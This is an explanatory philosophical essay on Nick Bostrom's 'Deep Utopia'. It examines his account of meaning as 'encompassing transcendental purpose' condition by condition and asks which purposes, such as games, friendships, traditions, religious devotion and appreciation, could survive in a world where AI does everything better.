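# Bostrom's account of meaning as "encompassing transcendental purpose" in Deep Utopia

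## Why would a world without practical problems threaten the meaning of life?

*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems. His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with how the development of machines far more capable than people might go wrong. *Deep Utopia* assumes that it goes right, and that people end up safe and rich with nobody needing them to do anything. In it Bostrom proposes an account of meaning that he calls "encompassing transcendental purpose" (ETP). On this account, the meaning of a person's life is a purpose that fills the life, that the person has strong reason to embrace, and whose justification comes from outside their everyday existence.

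*Deep Utopia* takes the form of fictional lectures that an older version of Bostrom gives over a week, with handouts, set readings and interruptions from students. Three friends who have gatecrashed the course discuss it afterwards at the public baths. In a review, Hammerton (2024) found the book too open-ended, because Bostrom hedges on several key questions and never draws a conventional conclusion. This was at least partly deliberate. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that the book does not state a thesis and then argue for it. He wants to equip readers to think about the questions for themselves, and he hopes that whoever one day has to decide what kind of future humanity wants will have read it first. The ETP account is therefore exploratory, and Hammerton notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its competitors.

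According to Hammerton, Bostrom gives two reasons for considering so remote a condition. One is that civilisation may soon face consequential choices about its future and should think about them beforehand. The other is that extreme conditions can work as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator" for values. In ordinary life, a job provides income, company, a sense of being useful and something to do all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these a person would miss. Imagining them separately makes this easier to judge. This second reason seems to hold even for someone who thinks the imagined world will never arrive.

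### The solved world

Bostrom starts from "technological maturity", which a Goodreads review of *Deep Utopia* quotes him as defining as a condition in which capabilities exist that give "a level of control over nature that is close to the maximum" ever achievable. A "solved world" is a technologically mature world that has also overcome its practical problems, including political ones. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom listed obstacles to reaching it, among them getting AI systems to do what people want, stopping people from using them for war or oppression, and treating digital minds decently. He sets all of these aside to ask what comes afterwards. He treats AI as the likely route because, although people with unlimited time could in principle write a separate program for every task in the economy, building one system that learns all the tasks seems far easier.

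Some desires would still go unmet in a solved world. Positional goods, whose value lies in having more than someone else, stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) gives the example of coming first in a contest, and Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. Bostrom thinks such rivalry mostly would not keep people busy, because wanting more gives a person a reason to work only if work would get them more. When machines do everything better and more cheaply, nobody pays for human labour, so neither billionaire could get a longer yacht by working. Bostrom allows some exceptions, but expects something close to full unemployment.

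Bostrom calls the resulting state "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose depends on human effort any more. On Clearer Thinking, he compared the human soul to an insect with an exoskeleton, because necessities such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth have always given human lives their shape from the outside. Without these necessities, it is unclear whether anything would still give a life structure, or whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs".

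### Shallow and deep redundancy

Most discussion of automation concerns the loss of paid work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy and regards as the lesser problem. According to Hammerton, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture as the remedy, in which education prepares people for hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and conversation instead of employment, and cites historical cases in support. Wealth alone does not create such a culture. Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would by now scarcely need to work, but Bostrom roughly estimates that they work about 25 per cent less and have taken most of the gains as consumption, much of it in competition for positional goods.

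Shallow redundancy leaves most of a person's reasons for acting intact. Someone who has lost a job can still exercise for better health, learn Italian to read Dante, or dig a garden because it needs digging. Deep redundancy removes the practical point of these activities too.

Exercise is the simplest case. People often run for the results, such as a stronger heart, a slimmer body or a better mood. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body while its owner sleeps. With these robots and a direct way to produce the mood, people could get the same results without running. They might still love running for its own sake, but they would lose a thought that now motivates many people to run, because "I ought to go, it's good for me" would no longer be true.

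Learning would continue to require effort for longer. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom describes what it would take to download a skill into a brain. A machine would first have to read the existing connections between neurons, possibly trillions of them, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging old memories or altering the personality too much, and physically make those changes. He thinks this would require mature superintelligence, and that until then reading, thinking and talking remain the best way to learn. At technological maturity, though, a person could learn Italian overnight, so years of study would no longer be necessary.

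According to Arena Magazine's review of the book, Bostrom finds that many activities people value in themselves have a large instrumental component and lose their appeal without it. Even the purpose of parenting is threatened if an artificial nanny would raise the child better, although Bostrom thinks relationships are among the areas where purpose is more likely to survive.

In each case the good result remains, whether a fit body or a thriving child, but the person no longer plays a part in bringing it about. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom described purpose as something worthwhile that a person must work towards over a period of time, using a range of their abilities. A shortcut provides the worthwhile thing but makes the work unnecessary. People could refuse the shortcut, or set themselves goals that rule it out, as golfers do. The discussion of particular purposes considers whether such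 goals are enough to give people purpose.

### Why feeling better would not settle it

A quick reply is that people at technological maturity would have what Bostrom calls autopotency, the power to change their own minds and bodies at will. If idleness made them miserable or life felt empty, they could change those feelings. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander points out that people already describe drug trips and mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives, and that utopians could have such experiences on demand.

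Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important single thing in a future without practical problems, and that getting rid of the bad in present life could be reason enough to want such a future. But a life can be boring even if the person living it never feels bored. Bostrom discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who lives as software and has rewired himself to be enthralled by carving furniture legs, which he does many thousands of times. Peer is never bored, but most readers will judge that his life is boring and that his delight in it makes the case stranger.

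Bostrom also sees a drawback to editing the feeling away. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Deep Utopia*, quotes him as saying that eliminating boredom would distance people from "the normative ideal that our attitudes should match reality". For example, a man who takes a pill that makes him proud of a book he never wrote has a pleasant feeling that doesn't match reality. Alexander concludes that people in utopia could likewise feel happy and full of meaning even if their lives were empty.

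Autopotency might make matters worse in one respect. At present, a person's sense that their life matters is some evidence, however poor, about whether it does. If a utopian could feel this as strongly as they chose, whatever their life was like, the feeling would no longer be evidence.

### Meaning in life, and what it is not

Whether a contented utopian could be mistaken depends on what meaning is. Philosophers separate two questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026) explains. One is about the meaning *of* life, the point of the human species as a whole or even of the universe. The other is about meaning *in* life, which one person's life can have more of than another's. Most analytic philosophers now study the second question, and Bostrom's account addresses it too. A person's life could still get its meaning from something far outside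 that person. Thaddeus Metz, a leading theorist of the subject, argues in *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* (2015) that one can ask whether a particular woman's life gets its meaning from God without asking what humanity is for.

Meaning also differs from happiness. The standard illustration is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users whatever experiences they would enjoy. Time in the machine could be happy, but few people offer it as an example of a meaningful life. Meaning can also come without happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who gains meaning by giving up their own well-being for others, and van Gogh, whose life seems to have gained meaning from success after his death. People in a utopia could therefore be happy without having meaningful lives, and a shortage of meaning would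 not by itself show that utopia was a bad place to live.

The most important distinction for utopia is between subjectivists and objectivists about meaning. Subjectivists hold that a life is meaningful if the person cares about what they spend it on. Objectivists hold that some things are worth caring about and others are not, whatever anyone feels. In the classic test case, from 1970, Richard Taylor imagined that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever had also implanted in him a passion for pushing stones. Subjectivists can say that this passion makes his life meaningful, while objectivists will reply that his life is still meaningless and that he is now deluded about it. Autopotent people could give themselves such passions. On a simple subjectivist theory, then, a solved world has no lasting problem of meaning, because anyone who lacked meaning could change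 their desires, so the threat is serious only if objectivists are at least partly right.

Theories of meaning also divide over God and the soul. Supernaturalists hold that meaning, or at least the greatest kind of it, requires one or the other. On the oldest version of this view, a life has meaning to the extent that it fulfils a purpose God has assigned. If God wants a particular person's worship, a machine cannot take over that task, even if it could pray better. Naturalists think the physical world is enough for meaning, but they have no such assurance that machines won't take over the tasks that provide it. The theory Bostrom examines most closely is naturalist and objectivist.

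### Metz's theory and the missing ingredient

Metz proposed this theory in his book *Meaning in Life* (2013) and summarises it in Morioka's collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015). He looked for what unites the standard examples of meaningful lives, which philosophers group as the good, the true and the beautiful (roughly, helping people, gaining knowledge and making art). He concluded that a life is especially meaningful insofar as the person exercises reason in a robust and sophisticated way and directs it towards the fundamental conditions of human existence.

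Something is "fundamental" to a domain here if it accounts for much of the rest of that domain, as H2O does for water. Space-time and gravity are fundamental to the environment people live in, communication and labour to how the species developed, and character to how a person lives. On this view, a physicist who works out how gravity behaves has a more meaningful project than someone who counts the blades of grass on a lawn, even if the counting takes as much care, because much more depends on gravity.

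According to Hammerton, Bostrom acknowledges that life in deep utopia would lack one of the crucial ingredients of meaning on Metz's theory. In that theory, a person whose life is meaningful is oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value in the world. A utopian could have this orientation, and greater reasoning power than anyone alive now. But if she works on a disease, machines will already have cured it or will do so sooner without her. If she composes a quartet to enrich the world's music, they can supply a better one. Her effort leaves the world no better than it would have been, so her life lacks the part of meaning that consists in producing value.

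The size of the deficit depends on how much of Metz's theory rests on producing things, and his own statements suggest that not all of it does. In his summary for Morioka's collection, he says that people can engage with the fundamental conditions by discovering or protecting them, but also by expressing respect for them or appreciating them. Redundancy threatens discovery and protection, but not obviously appreciation. Metz also denies that meaning depends solely on a life's good long-term consequences. However, he thinks a life has meaning as a whole as well as in its parts. Hasko von Kriegstein, a critic writing in the same collection, lists the patterns that Metz thinks add to the meaning of the whole, including variety, improvement over time and influence after death. Variety should be easy to find in utopia, but influence would be scarce where nothing depends on what anyone does, and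 someone who has already reached the limit of their abilities cannot keep improving. On Metz's theory, then, it seems a utopian life would have some meaning but lack much of what makes the lives of great scientists and reformers stand out.

Bostrom argues that a virtuous person in utopia could still be oriented towards the good by loving it and appreciating it where it already exists. Utopia would offer better opportunities for this than the present world does, because there would be more good things to love and people could enlarge their capacity to understand them. He asks why loving what is good, and seeing clearly why it is good, would not be enough to make a life meaningful.

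## What does the account say, condition by condition?

Bostrom takes this thought further with a theory of his own about what it is for something to be the meaning of a person's life. As a Goodreads review gives the definition, a purpose P is the meaning of a person S's life if and only if three conditions hold:

- (i) P is encompassing for S;
- (ii) S has a strong reason to embrace P;
- (iii) that reason comes from "a context of justification that is external to S's mundane existence".

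Bostrom asks which purpose, if any, *is* the meaning of a given life, whereas most philosophers ask how meaningful a life is, and most agree that this is a matter of degree. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he says that people who name the meaning of their lives are declaring what they are about, what they stand for and what they are "ultimately up to". He compares asking someone for the meaning of life with asking them to recommend a shoe size, because the answer varies from person to person. This is why S appears in every condition.

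### A purpose that fills a life

On the most natural reading, a purpose is encompassing if it takes up much of a person's time, energy and attention, and shapes much of what else they do. Someone who gives blood twice a year has an excellent reason to do so, based on other people's needs, but their life is not about giving blood. Without the encompassing condition, minor but worthwhile activities like this would count as the meaning of someone's life.

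How much of a life a purpose fills depends partly on how long the life is. Twenty years of raising a child is a quarter of an eighty-year life, but only 2 per cent of a thousand-year one. People at technological maturity might live that long or longer, so some purposes that are encompassing now would not be encompassing for them.

It is less clear whether S must already have taken up the purpose. P may have to actually fill S's life, or it may be enough that P *would* fill it if S took it up. Condition (ii) requires only a reason to embrace P, and someone can have a reason to do something without doing it. If the weaker reading is right, a woman who has every reason to go into medicine but drifts between office jobs has a meaning to her life that she has not found. That fits how people talk about searching for the meaning of their lives. But Bostrom's gloss fits the stronger reading better,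 because a person can't be "up to" something they haven't started.

### A strong reason to embrace it

The requirement of a strong reason seems meant to exclude lives devoted to pointless pursuits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists examples that philosophers have used against subjectivism, including a person who keeps exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, one who perfects long-distance spitting, and one who collects a big ball of string. The string collector's enjoyment may give him some reason to continue, but hardly a strong reason to build his life around string.

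A subjectivist might disagree, because if all reasons come from what people want, a collector with enough passion for string has a very strong reason to collect it. Condition (ii) therefore excludes trivial pursuits only if some reasons, or at least the strength of some reasons, do not depend on the person's desires. Another reader, in notes on Goodreads, mentions that Bostrom sets out a spectrum from subjective to objective views, but objects that it is really a switch, which flips once someone treats a notion like "best for the world" as a thing in its own right. Which side of that switch one is on matters a good deal for judging the string collector.

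Bostrom writes that S *has* a strong reason, which suggests that the reason must hold in fact, since people normally distinguish having a reason from thinking that one has it. A man who wrongly believes that the building is on fire thinks he has a strong reason to jump out of the window, but he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some subjectivists instead ground meaning in a person's own judgement that they have good reason to value something highly for its own sake. The factual reading also fits Bostrom's wider argument. If conviction were enough, anyone with autopotency could give their life meaning by installing the conviction, and this would be the same mismatch between attitude and reality that he objects to in editing away boredom.

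Suppose a researcher has spent years looking for a cure, and another laboratory found it last Tuesday, but she has not heard yet. She has a strong reason to go on given what she knows, but little or none given the facts. Bostrom's definition is compatible with either standard. On the stricter standard, which goes by the facts, her life lost its meaning on Tuesday without her noticing. That sounds harsh, but an objectivist could accept it, since objectivists already think that people can be wrong about whether their lives have meaning.

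None of the three conditions requires success. A researcher who works on a disease for forty years and never cures it can still have had a purpose that was the meaning of her life. Her prospects matter only indirectly, because people usually lack a strong reason to embrace a hopeless project. Hammerton regards the lack of a success requirement as crucial to the theory. A purpose such as coming to understand and love what is good may have no point of completion, so it would be odd if it could give life meaning only once achieved.

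### A justification from outside everyday life

On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom imagined a medieval peasant who does backbreaking work from morning until dusk and dreams of a land of plenty. Getting enough to eat fills the peasant's life, and he could hardly have a stronger reason to pursue it. If the definition stopped at condition (ii), staying alive would be the meaning of his life. Condition (iii) excludes this because his own hunger, an ordinary part of his existence, justifies the work. The verdict might change if he worked mainly for his children or his village. That depends on how much of family and village life counts as "mundane", which is vague.

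The peasant's case matters for utopia because earning the rent and similar necessities mostly fail condition (iii) already. On this account, losing them would not by itself take away meaning, though it would take away structure and often purpose. The more serious danger is that technology would also remove people's reasons to pursue things beyond their own everyday needs.

One motive for requiring an outside source is that everyday reasons tend to be circular. A person works to pay for the car, and needs the car to get to work. Each step makes sense, but someone who asks what the whole arrangement is for wants an answer from outside it. Robert Nozick gave a more ambitious version of this argument in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He argued that a limited thing can get its meaning only from something else that has meaning. A man's life might get meaning from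 his marriage to someone important, her importance might come from her work, and the work would need a further source. On this argument, the series can end only in something so all-encompassing that nothing lies beyond it, and that is God.

Bostrom's condition is much easier to meet. The justification has to come from outside S's ordinary life, but it can come from within someone else's. Patients' suffering can justify a researcher's work even if the patients' importance doesn't derive from anything further. Nozick later allowed that a thing could get its meaning from something that is valuable for its own sake, such as a beautiful object, and that need not itself be meaningful.

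Bostrom seems to use "transcendental" to mean only that the justification for the purpose goes beyond the person's everyday concerns. This does not seem to require anything supernatural. God could supply the justification, but so could sick strangers, the truth about physics, or a tradition that began long before the person was born. Kant's technical use of the word, for the conditions that make experience possible, doesn't appear to be relevant here.

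Some religious philosophers hold that only God could be the source of objective values. If they are right and there is no God, the researcher has no objective reason to cure anyone, and her purpose fails condition (ii) if that condition requires objective reasons. But this argument is about where reasons come from, and it would count equally against the several existing secular accounts of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is "far from clear" that objective value could come only from God's will.

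### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to four lives, on the reading that the reason must hold in fact.

| Life | (i) Encompassing? | (ii) Strong reason? | (iii) Outside everyday existence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer, who has rewired himself to delight in carving furniture legs | Yes | No | No | Fails (ii), and (iii) even if his delight counts as a strong reason |
| A believer serving a divine plan | Yes | Only if the plan exists and is worth serving | Yes, if the plan exists | Passes if the plan is real; otherwise fails (ii) |
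| A researcher devoted to curing a disease | Yes | Yes, while the disease needs curing | Yes | Passes |
| A person absorbed in career advancement | Yes | Perhaps | No | Fails (iii) |

Peer's case shows why Bostrom needs both a strong reason and an outside source for it. Carving table legs makes Peer enormously happy, which could count as a strong reason to carve. But the reason doesn't come from outside him, because he gave himself the taste for carving and the happiness is his own. If a friend needed a table, Peer would have an outside reason to carve four legs, but not thousands.

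If there is no divine plan, the believer's life may still have a meaning. Suppose she has spent it running a kitchen for the homeless because she thinks God wants her to. She has a strong reason to run it whether or not God exists, because people are hungry. The meaning of her life would then be feeding people, although she would describe it differently.

The careerist may have good reasons to seek promotion, such as a higher salary or more interesting work, but these reasons come from the careerist's own circumstances. A nurse who wants to run her hospital because the wards are dangerous might look just as ambitious, but her career is a means to a purpose justified by the patients' needs.

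The researcher meets all three conditions today. Of the four people, she is also the one for whom advanced AI would most directly threaten the meaning of her life. Once machines could find cures faster without her, the patients would matter as much as before, but their suffering would no longer give her a strong reason to do the research herself.

### God's purpose and Metz's theory

Bostrom's account and the view that meaning lies in fulfilling God's purpose both tie meaning to a purpose that matters because of something outside the person. They differ on whether the purpose has to come from God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the lives of Einstein, Mandela and Picasso seem meaningful even if there is no God, and that even religiously inclined philosophers have found this hard to deny. Bostrom can accept these lives as meaningful. Mandela's struggle against apartheid,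 for example, filled much of his life, and the injustice done to millions of people gave him a strong reason to take it up.

Bostrom also separates being *given* a purpose from having a reason to embrace it. In the original myth, the gods assign Sisyphus his task, so it comes from outside his ordinary life. It also fills his time, but he has no good reason to embrace it. Kurt Baier objected in 1957 that God would degrade people by making them for a purpose. Some philosophers who press this objection worry that people would have to defer to the aims of a superior being. A defender of Bostrom's account could reply that people lack strong reason to embrace a degrading purpose, so it would not be the meaning of their lives, whoever assigned it. Many theists would say that God's perfect goodness rules out such a purpose. If they are right, a divine purpose would satisfy Bostrom's conditions for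 anyone whose life it filled.

Hammerton identifies the account as Bostrom's own. This seems right, because a person can do well by Metz's standard without any single purpose that fills her life. At least one reviewer has credited the account to Metz, which is easy to do because Bostrom discusses Metz's theory at length. Hammerton adds that the elements of Bostrom's theory are familiar and only their combination is somewhat original, which also seems fair. Subjectivists have long connected meaning with absorption in an activity, objectivists have insisted that the activity be worth being absorbed in, and the religious tradition has looked for a source of meaning beyond ordinary life.

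Metz's and Bostrom's theories can differ about the same person. Suppose a woman makes an important discovery in her twenties, loses interest in science, and later writes songs that people love. On Metz's theory, each achievement adds meaning to her life. On Bostrom's, she may have had a purpose at each stage without any of them being the meaning of her life, unless something connected them. The theories also differ about van Gogh's posthumous success, which Metz can count towards the meaning of his life. Under Bostrom's definition, that success seems to add nothing directly, though it might show that van Gogh had a stronger reason to paint than anyone realised while he was alive.

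The most important difference for utopia is that Bostrom drops the requirement, which Hammerton finds in Metz, that people actually produce value. He requires only that they have a strong reason, from outside their everyday lives, to embrace a purpose large enough to fill their lives.

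## Which purposes could still give life meaning when AI can do everything better?

The researcher's reason to look for a cure depends on her effort being needed for the result, and advanced AI threatens every reason of this kind. Bostrom's definition also allows other kinds of reasons, so the optimistic answer depends on whether people would still have strong ones. Two kinds seem promising. In the first, a person's own action is part of what someone else wants. A mother who wants her son to visit doesn't want a robot that looks like him, however well it talks. The second kind doesn't involve producing anything. For example, the beauty of a piece of music is a reason to listen to it.

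A reason could still hold after automation but be weak or concern only a small part of life, so each candidate purpose has to meet all three conditions.

### Games

On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom pointed out that a golfer's goal includes a limit on the means. The player must get the ball into eighteen holes with a golf club, even though it would be easier to carry it round and drop it in. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that rule out technological shortcuts. Bostrom calls these artificial purposes. They give people something to pursue, and the pursuit may be valuable in itself.

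Hammerton notes that AI could design such challenges to suit people's enhanced abilities. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom told Raskin that as children, he and his friends invented a new game almost every day and changed the rules when a game wasn't fun. He thinks people might all become like children again, with machines helping to make up the games but people still having to play them.

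In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. He imagines a computer that can predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he will lift in two years. The gold medal would go to whichever of the most gifted competitors missed the fewest training sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one and win. Even defining an unfair advantage would be hard.

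One reply is that a goal's rules can limit bodies and forecasts as well as tools. Bostrom briefly mentions "utopia-free zones", where no machine would rescue a climber who fell, and Alexander himself wonders about extending them to places where nobody understands genetics. Sport would need many more rules than it has now, but that doesn't seem like a decisive objection. Besides, many people lift weights with no hope of winning anything.

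Even if games survive, they mostly fail Bostrom's test for meaning. A woman who plays golf every day for a century has a purpose that fills her life. Her enjoyment and the value of doing something difficult well might give her a strong reason to play. But her purpose fails condition (iii), because she took up golf to have something to do, and that is a concern of her own everyday existence.

A game can give its players an outside reason to play if other people care about it. Alexander's example is the World Cup. If millions of people long to see their country win, a striker has a reason to train that doesn't come from his own need for something to do, and a robot striker would not give the fans what they want. The rules of football are as arbitrary as those of golf, but the striker didn't make up the fans' hopes.

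### A purpose given by a friend

Bostrom grants that some people will regard artificial purposes as fake, so he looks for natural ones, which exist independently of a person's decision to set themselves a goal. In his simplest case, one person, A, wants another, B, to have what B wants, and B wants A to do a particular thing without help. If A has a machine do it, neither gets what they want, so A has to do it personally, however good machines become.

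Bostrom adds that people could deliberately give their friends purposes. Someone could adopt a wish for a friend to do something, or arrange to be happier if the friend did it.

Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". In his version, one friend pledges to be sad unless the other climbs Everest, using technology to induce the sadness if necessary. This gives the climber the purpose of saving the friend from sadness, and the friend does some good by providing that purpose. But neither would make the arrangement if they weren't already short of purposes.

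Autopotency makes the difficulty worse. If the sad friend could remove the sadness at will, the climber could help more easily by talking the friend out of the pledge than by climbing. The arrangement was meant to rule out this kind of shortcut.

Bostrom himself gave the best reply, although he was discussing his own example and not answering Alexander. He called the case of A and B "a bit hokey" and said that subtler versions of it are common. The pledge seems gimmicky because one friend adopted a wish *so that* the other would have something to do. Most wishes people have about one another don't start that way. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed if their friend lets an AI write it, even if the speech is very good, because they wanted the friend to put some thought into it. They didn't form that wish to give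 the friend a purpose.

Bostrom calls this source of purpose "sociocultural entanglement". Cuthbertson's examples in *AI and the meaning of life* are caring for a loved one and making a gift by hand to express a particular feeling. A child's drawing for its parents is another thing AI could not do better.

A wedding speech takes perhaps a week, so it fails condition (i) even if the reason to write it is strong. Raising a child can fill decades, but Bostrom gives reasons both for and against doing it oneself. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes from the book, he says that if machines made perfect parents, people would be "slightly harming" their children by looking after them themselves. But he told Bi that he thinks something would be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if nobody noticed any difference. He sees value in continuing a relationship between two particular people, and thinks anyone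 who cares about truth in relationships would object to the substitution.

Perhaps a machine could do chores such as changing nappies while the parent stayed with the child. But Bostrom's argument works best for relationships that already exist. It gives a mother a reason not to hand over the child she has, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to have a child.

The vagueness of "mundane" in condition (iii) causes more trouble here. If the wishes of friends and family are part of a person's everyday existence, A has a real purpose that cannot be the meaning of A's life. If only A's own needs count as mundane, B's wish comes from outside A's mundane existence, and A's purpose can meet the condition. The second reading seems better for Bostrom, who expects most of the natural purposes left in a solved world to come from other people and shared culture.

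Some public roles might qualify on either reading. Bostrom told Bi that people may still want human priests and politicians even if machines could do the same work. A priest's work can fill a life, and the reason for it can come from a congregation as well as from God. Alexander thinks politics is a plausible source of meaning that the book barely discusses. People would still have to decide, for instance, whether to allow zones where no one rescues a dying climber, even one who begs for it.

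### Traditions and ancestors

Traditions are Bostrom's main example of the subtler cases. Some traditions require people to take part themselves. If a community built robots to perform its rituals, the rituals would continue, but he thinks the community would not have kept up its tradition.

Keeping alive a language with four remaining speakers might be one such purpose. Machines could record every word and speak it perfectly to one another, but it would no longer be the language of a community. At technological maturity a young woman could learn it overnight, but this would hardly matter, because the point is for her to use it. Her reason to do so comes from something that began long before she was born. If she also teaches it to her children, writes in it and keeps the festivals that go with it, it could fill much of her life. She seems to meet all three conditions, provided that the language's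 survival is important enough to give her a strong reason.

Larger traditions give each person a weaker reason of this kind. A festival with ten million participants will survive if one of them stays at home, though that person may have other reasons to take part. The tradition also has to be worth keeping. Many old customs are cruel or dull, and the fact that only humans can carry them on is not a reason to do so.

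Ancestors can provide a more personal reason. Alexander reports the example of someone's hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine could store every fact about her life, but that would not fulfil her wish. Unlike the pledge between friends, her wish wasn't meant to keep anyone busy, and nobody can now talk her out of it.

However, remembering a grandmother takes little time, so an encompassing purpose would have to be something larger, such as carrying on her life's work. People also disagree about whether the wishes of the dead give anyone a strong reason to act. Those who think that only experiences matter will say that she can no longer benefit, although most people feel bound by a promise made at a deathbed.

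### Quiet values

Bostrom calls reasons like these "quiet values". He told Clearer Thinking that urgent tasks, such as preventing pain and fighting injustice, now fill people's minds and hide many subtler reasons for acting, just as the sun's brightness hides the stars during the day. If people one day completed the urgent tasks, they would notice the subtler reasons. Bostrom thinks it would then be appropriate to give quiet values more weight, as pupils widen at night to let in more light.

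The comparison raises a problem for condition (ii), which requires a strong reason. A star gives out the same light at noon and at midnight, but is easier to see at midnight. If quiet values are like stars, the reason to honour a grandmother would be no stronger in utopia than it is today, though fewer other reasons would compete with it. It could be the strongest reason a person has left and still be too weak to meet the condition.

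If "strong" just meant strong compared with the alternatives, condition (ii) would no longer exclude pointless lives. A man with nothing better to do than collect string, for example, would have a strong reason to collect it.

Bostrom said that the importance of quiet values would be "up-calibrated" once the things that are important now had gone, so it would make sense to care more about those values. This doesn't settle the matter, because although it clearly makes sense to spend more time on an activity when nothing urgent needs that time, having the time doesn't make the activity more worthwhile than it was before.

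A better defence is that some quiet values are already strong. Suppose an emergency calls a surgeon away from her daughter's wedding. She had a strong reason to stay, and the patient's need outweighed it without making it weak. If nobody needed emergency surgery any more, she could act on that strong reason. Bostrom's comparison with stars fits this defence, since a star can be enormous and still be invisible at noon. But the defence won't work for every quiet value. A man may have some reason to arrange his meals so that the colours go together, but that reason will never be strong, however much free time he has.

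Several modest reasons might also add up to a strong one. The woman who speaks her ancestors' language may also tend their graves and cook their food, and all of this could belong to one purpose of carrying on what they began.

The aesthetic reasons that Bostrom includes among the quiet values are harder to fit into his account. He points out that the aesthetic significance of an act often depends on who did it, why and how, so people who treated their lives as artworks would have to do many things themselves. Cuthbertson quotes him as imagining days that turn out as "little masterpieces". Such a project could fill a life. But a person's reason to make her own life beautiful seems to come from within that life. If beauty gives people reasons whether or not they care about it, however, the justification is external, much like the justification for protecting a beautiful building.

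Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is optimistic on more general grounds. He argues that meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. For example, people have mostly forgotten the cultural disputes that absorbed them a few years ago. This is good evidence that people in a solved world would *find* things meaningful, but weaker evidence that they would have strong reasons to, since people can become absorbed in almost anything.

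### Religious devotion

For a believer, the reason to worship may already be the strongest one there is. According to Alexander, religious and similar rituals are the book's best example of a purpose that doesn't depend on someone deciding to assign it. A robot can't go to church at Easter or fast on Yom Kippur on a person's behalf. In EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, Bostrom discusses why religion might survive the end of work or even become more necessary. He isn't promoting a creed. When Raskin asked whether he was religious, he called it a difficult question and said that he had no liturgical practices.

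A nun, like the believer serving a divine plan, passes Bostrom's test only if God exists and wants her worship. Alexander objects that superintelligence might settle that question. If God turned out not to exist, religious devotion would lose its justification. He thinks it would be almost as bad if one religion turned out to be true, because faith and mystery would disappear. Everyone would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would be like paying taxes to a power that punishes people who don't pay. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they could remove their own sinfulness with neurotechnology.

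The atheist outcome would do the damage Alexander fears, by revealing that the nun never had the reason she thought she had. Alexander wonders whether people who regretted learning the answer could go somewhere to have it erased from their minds. They might recover their faith that way, but not a reason for it. They could still keep the tradition. An atheist can fast on Yom Kippur because her grandparents did, although this may be a weaker reason than a divine command.

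If a religion turned out to be true, there would be a better reply to Alexander. Bostrom mentioned on Clearer Thinking that in some traditional conceptions, heaven consists of contemplating God's perfect goodness and responding with love and happiness. People there would have no doubts about God and nothing left to ask for, yet believers don't usually think that their worship would be pointless. Bostrom used the example to show how pleasure can be combined with contemplation, so this reply to Alexander is not his own.

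The comparison with taxes works only if worship is a payment to avoid punishment. An accountant can settle a person's tax bill, but if God wants that person's love, nobody else can give it for her. Bostrom's definition also doesn't require mystery, and certainty would remove the main doubt about whether the nun's purpose meets the definition.

Alexander is more persuasive about particular religious practices. People with no needs would have little to request in prayer, and those who had edited out their temptations would have little to confess beyond what they had done before the change. Some believers also value trusting God without proof, and proof would take that away. Praise and gratitude seem much less threatened than these practices.

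### Loving what is good

Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating good things could be enough for a meaningful life. This requires neither a God nor a friend whose wishes supply a purpose. Nobody can delegate it, because a machine that listens to a quartet does not appreciate it on someone else's behalf. Loving and appreciating good things also meets condition (iii) more easily than the other secular candidates. If the quartet is beautiful, its beauty gives people a reason to admire it that doesn't depend on their everyday needs.

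Technology could greatly expand what people can appreciate. Alexander describes utopians who have the critical refinement of Harold Bloom, the American literary critic, or who enjoy art that is as far beyond present humans as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. They could also contemplate scientific truths, even if machines had discovered them all.

Appreciation is less certain to fill a very long life. Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. He suggests that people could gradually change their standards of what is interesting to notice finer and finer distinctions. That is reasonable if the distinctions are worth noticing, but otherwise the art lover begins to resemble Peer, who changed himself to be enthralled by table legs. Bostrom also told Bi that people might ration their discoveries, as they would save the last bottles of a rare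 champagne for special occasions.

As for a strong reason, Alexander remarks that plenty of scholars already spend their lives on great books and nobody thinks their lives are meaningless. But today's scholars also teach students, correct mistakes and show others what to look for. A fairer test would be someone who reads superbly for eighty years and never tells anyone about it. Her life sounds enviable, but I suspect many people would hesitate to call it meaningful.

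Appreciation may also not be a purpose at all. When Bostrom described utopia to Clearer Thinking, he started with pleasure, added the contemplation of beauty, truth and goodness, and then said that this still lacked any activity, pursuit or purpose. Coming to understand and love what is good does count as a pursuit, because it normally takes years of effort, but a person with autopotency could install the finished understanding overnight.

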